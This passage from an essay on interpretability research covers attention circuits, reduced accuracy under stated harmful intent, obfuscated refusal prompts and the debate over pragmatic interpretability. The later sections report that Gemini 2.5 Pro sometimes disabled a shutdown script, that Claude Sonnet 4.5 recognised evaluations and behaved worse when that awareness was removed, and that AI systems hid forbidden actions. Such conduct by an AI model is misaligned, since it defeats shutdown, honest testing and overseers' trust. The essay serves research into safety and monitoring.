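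In the yellow case, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in these heads' query-side input. The heads' attention shifted and the answer changed to "No". This is good evidence that the pairing of features has a causal role, because the intervention changed only the input that determines where the heads attend. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. It is still unknown how many kinds of mismatch they can detect.

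Others have tried to explain attention without Anthropic's tools. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a small number of interpretable directions in the space where a head compares queries with keys, and attributes the head's attention scores to them. It applies this method to open Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes an attempt to replace both attention and the MLP layers in GPT-2. One kind of transcoder reproduces the queries and keys, another the values that the heads move, and a third the MLP outputs. The query and key transcoders use about 10 to 20 active features per token and learn to reproduce every head's attention pattern. Such a substitute could recompute its attention after an intervention instead of keeping it frozen, but it would also have more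 parts that might reproduce the original's outputs by different steps.

### Withholding an answer through attention

The most detailed use of this repair concerns questions that Haiku gets wrong when the prompt gives a reason to withhold the answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote 129 two-option questions for *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, then added a statement that the user meant to do something harmful with the answer.

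| Condition | Haiku's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No stated intent | 100% |
| Harmful intent stated | 48.1% |
| Same, with a "harm detection" feature strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |
| Same, with a "refuse and redirect" feature suppressed | 93% |

Guessing between two options would score about 50%, and a model that always identified the right answer but chose the other would score 0%. The drop to 48.1% therefore looks more like interference with the choice than a consistent reversal of it.

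The researchers tested two simpler explanations and found evidence against both. One was that Haiku had come to treat the wrong option as true, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. The other was that a late step had reversed a correct choice. In that case, the heads that normally fetch the correct answer should still have attended to it, but they often attended to the wrong one.

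The cause they identified is a negative interaction between query and key features. The query feature, which they call "refuse and redirect", fires on text in which an assistant detects harm and offers something else. The key features are for harmful content. In one of the heads that select answers, the pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The same query feature hardly interacted with "correct answer" features.

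An invented example shows how this could change an answer. Suppose the correct option gets 3 from the usual pair and −3.5 from the harm pair, for a total of −0.5, while the wrong option scores 0. The correct option then receives 38% of the attention divided between the two. If adding harm activity to the wrong option lowers its score to −1, the correct option's share rises to 62%. This may be why making a wrong answer look harmful improved Haiku's accuracy.

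By the same arithmetic, removing the harm feature from the correct option should also work, but in Haiku it did not work consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features across many layers may represent harm. They also found that error components interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not worked out. So they have identified an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

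The recovery to 93% is strong evidence for that part, because random damage to a model probably wouldn't fix nearly all its mistakes. Suppressing the feature only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers had the same effect, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. They published the work among informal notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary.

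### When nearly every node is an error

Explaining attention does not help if the features are missing. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and oddly placed capitals to ask Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, and Haiku refused. Refusal features are active where its reply begins, but almost every node on the misspelled words is an error node. Because error nodes have no inputs, the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

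They do not find this surprising, since the transcoder had seen little text of this kind. But it seriously limits safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts. Graphs are therefore likely to be least complete for the inputs that most need explaining. Larger transcoders can learn more features, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees no sign that the approximation errors of such tools will disappear.

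Labels also hide some of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature fired on only some of the prompts, so it must represent something narrower than its label. Features became narrower as the transcoders grew, so enlarging a transcoder to reduce its errors can make this problem worse.

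### Features that stay silent

A graph of active features also misses causes that work by keeping something switched off. Lindsey and colleagues invented the name Michael Batkin and asked Haiku which sport he plays. Haiku apologised that it could not find such a person. The graph traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire on almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Declining to answer therefore seems to be Haiku's default.

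Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and this suppression is an essential part of why Haiku answers. But the suppressed features are inactive and pass nothing on, so they don't appear in an ordinary graph of this prompt. The researchers found the connection by comparing the two prompts and then adding the "can't answer" features to the Jordan graph.

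Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. Most effects also required much stronger activity than the features normally have. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

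The partial account still helps explain one of Haiku's mistakes. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because Karpathy's name was familiar to Haiku but his papers were not. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, Haiku eventually declined to answer.

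Contrasting prompts work if a researcher already suspects which features have been switched off. Nearly all of the transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, so inspecting them all isn't practical. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones become active. Suppose the "can't answer" group has a default input of 2, and a known name contributes −4. Removing the name's contribution returns the group's input to 2, which reveals the connection. But if a "known answer" feature contributes another −4, removing only one of the two contributions leaves the input at −2, and the group stays inactive. The researcher would then have to remove features in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of active features.

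Studying weights instead of single prompts does not avoid the problem, because the usual corrections for interference discard pairs of features that never fire together.

### Judging research by concrete problems

Given these gaps, researchers may ask whether they need a complete causal account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems expected in more powerful ones. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

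The main example used to argue that a partial account is enough comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers didn't need a circuit showing how it recognised them. They subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

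In another case, the DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. This too was a causal experiment, but the team changed the prompt rather than the network's internals.

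Nanda and colleagues doubt that full reverse-engineering will succeed soon, partly because of approximation error and partly because networks compensate for removed parts, which makes interventions hard to interpret. They do not call for such work to stop, describing it as "one bet among several", and they recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have the transcoders. But they think a method should be judged by the problems it solves, and that a lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that it is useful.

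Anthropic's team, which had developed circuit tracing, announced a related change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

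One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances led to its decision.

### How much understanding each use needs

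Different aims require different causal evidence. A monitor can work without identifying a cause, as long as some pattern of activity reliably appears when a model misbehaves. But it may fail without warning if further training or a new kind of task breaks that association.

Steering needs evidence about the effects of an intervention. For Sonnet, it was enough that subtracting a direction changed the model's behaviour in tests. But Nanda and colleagues point out that researchers have to check that the subtraction removes the model's awareness of the test, rather than causing the new behaviour as a side effect. The 8% is evidence of how Sonnet behaves outside tests only if the subtraction passes this check.

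An explanation must meet the highest standard when it is used to investigate an incident. Saying that an agent hid its action because it expected to be stopped implies that it would not have hidden the action otherwise. This is a counterfactual claim, like the claim that Haiku answered "Austin" because of its Texas features. A higher-level description may be easier to test than a graph of thousands of features, but it needs the same kind of evidence.

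### The case for continuing with circuits

Critics of the pragmatic view doubt that anyone can tell in advance which understanding will be useful. A reader commenting on the DeepMind post asks whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, or would have got far by pursuing only plans expected to work within ten years. This is a fair reason to be wary of short deadlines, but it does not show that circuit research is more likely to produce a breakthrough than other basic research.

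*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects more specifically that proxy tasks judge methods that look inside a model by the same score as methods that use only its inputs and outputs, even though the former take more resources. Researchers would then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer, since they also accept correct predictions from a hypothesis about a model's workings as a proxy task. Using a circuit to predict a surprising error on new inputs would meet this standard.

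The study of harmful intent showed that Haiku still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, and that the interference happened before the heads fetched an answer. A pragmatist could ask whether a direction made from prompts with and without the harmful statement would have restored accuracy just as well, with much less effort. Even if it had, it would not have revealed either finding, and someone who wanted to know whether other kinds of request trigger the same mechanism would need both. Goel and colleagues used them to find a feature for medical symptoms that also interacts negatively with "refuse and redirect", which fits Haiku's tendency to send people with symptoms to a doctor.

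Circuit work may also be getting easier. Cammarata describes an approach in which AI agents run many experiments on a network's neurons to test explanations. The DeepMind team wrote its statement almost a year before this neuron work appeared, so the team's disappointment mainly concerns older methods. At Anthropic, research on components continued during the change of priorities. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from August 2026, still describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program. Shone and Dunlap published their neuron studies through Anthropic's fellowship programme only days before the announcement.

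Both teams were deciding how to spend researchers' time, and their statements don't bear directly on whether an edge in a graph is causal. Accurate graphs could take too long to produce for a safety investigation, while a steering direction could be useful even if nobody knows how it works. For example, a change in priorities makes it less likely that someone will run an experiment to decide between the two graphs of the MIT licence, but it gives no reason to prefer either graph.
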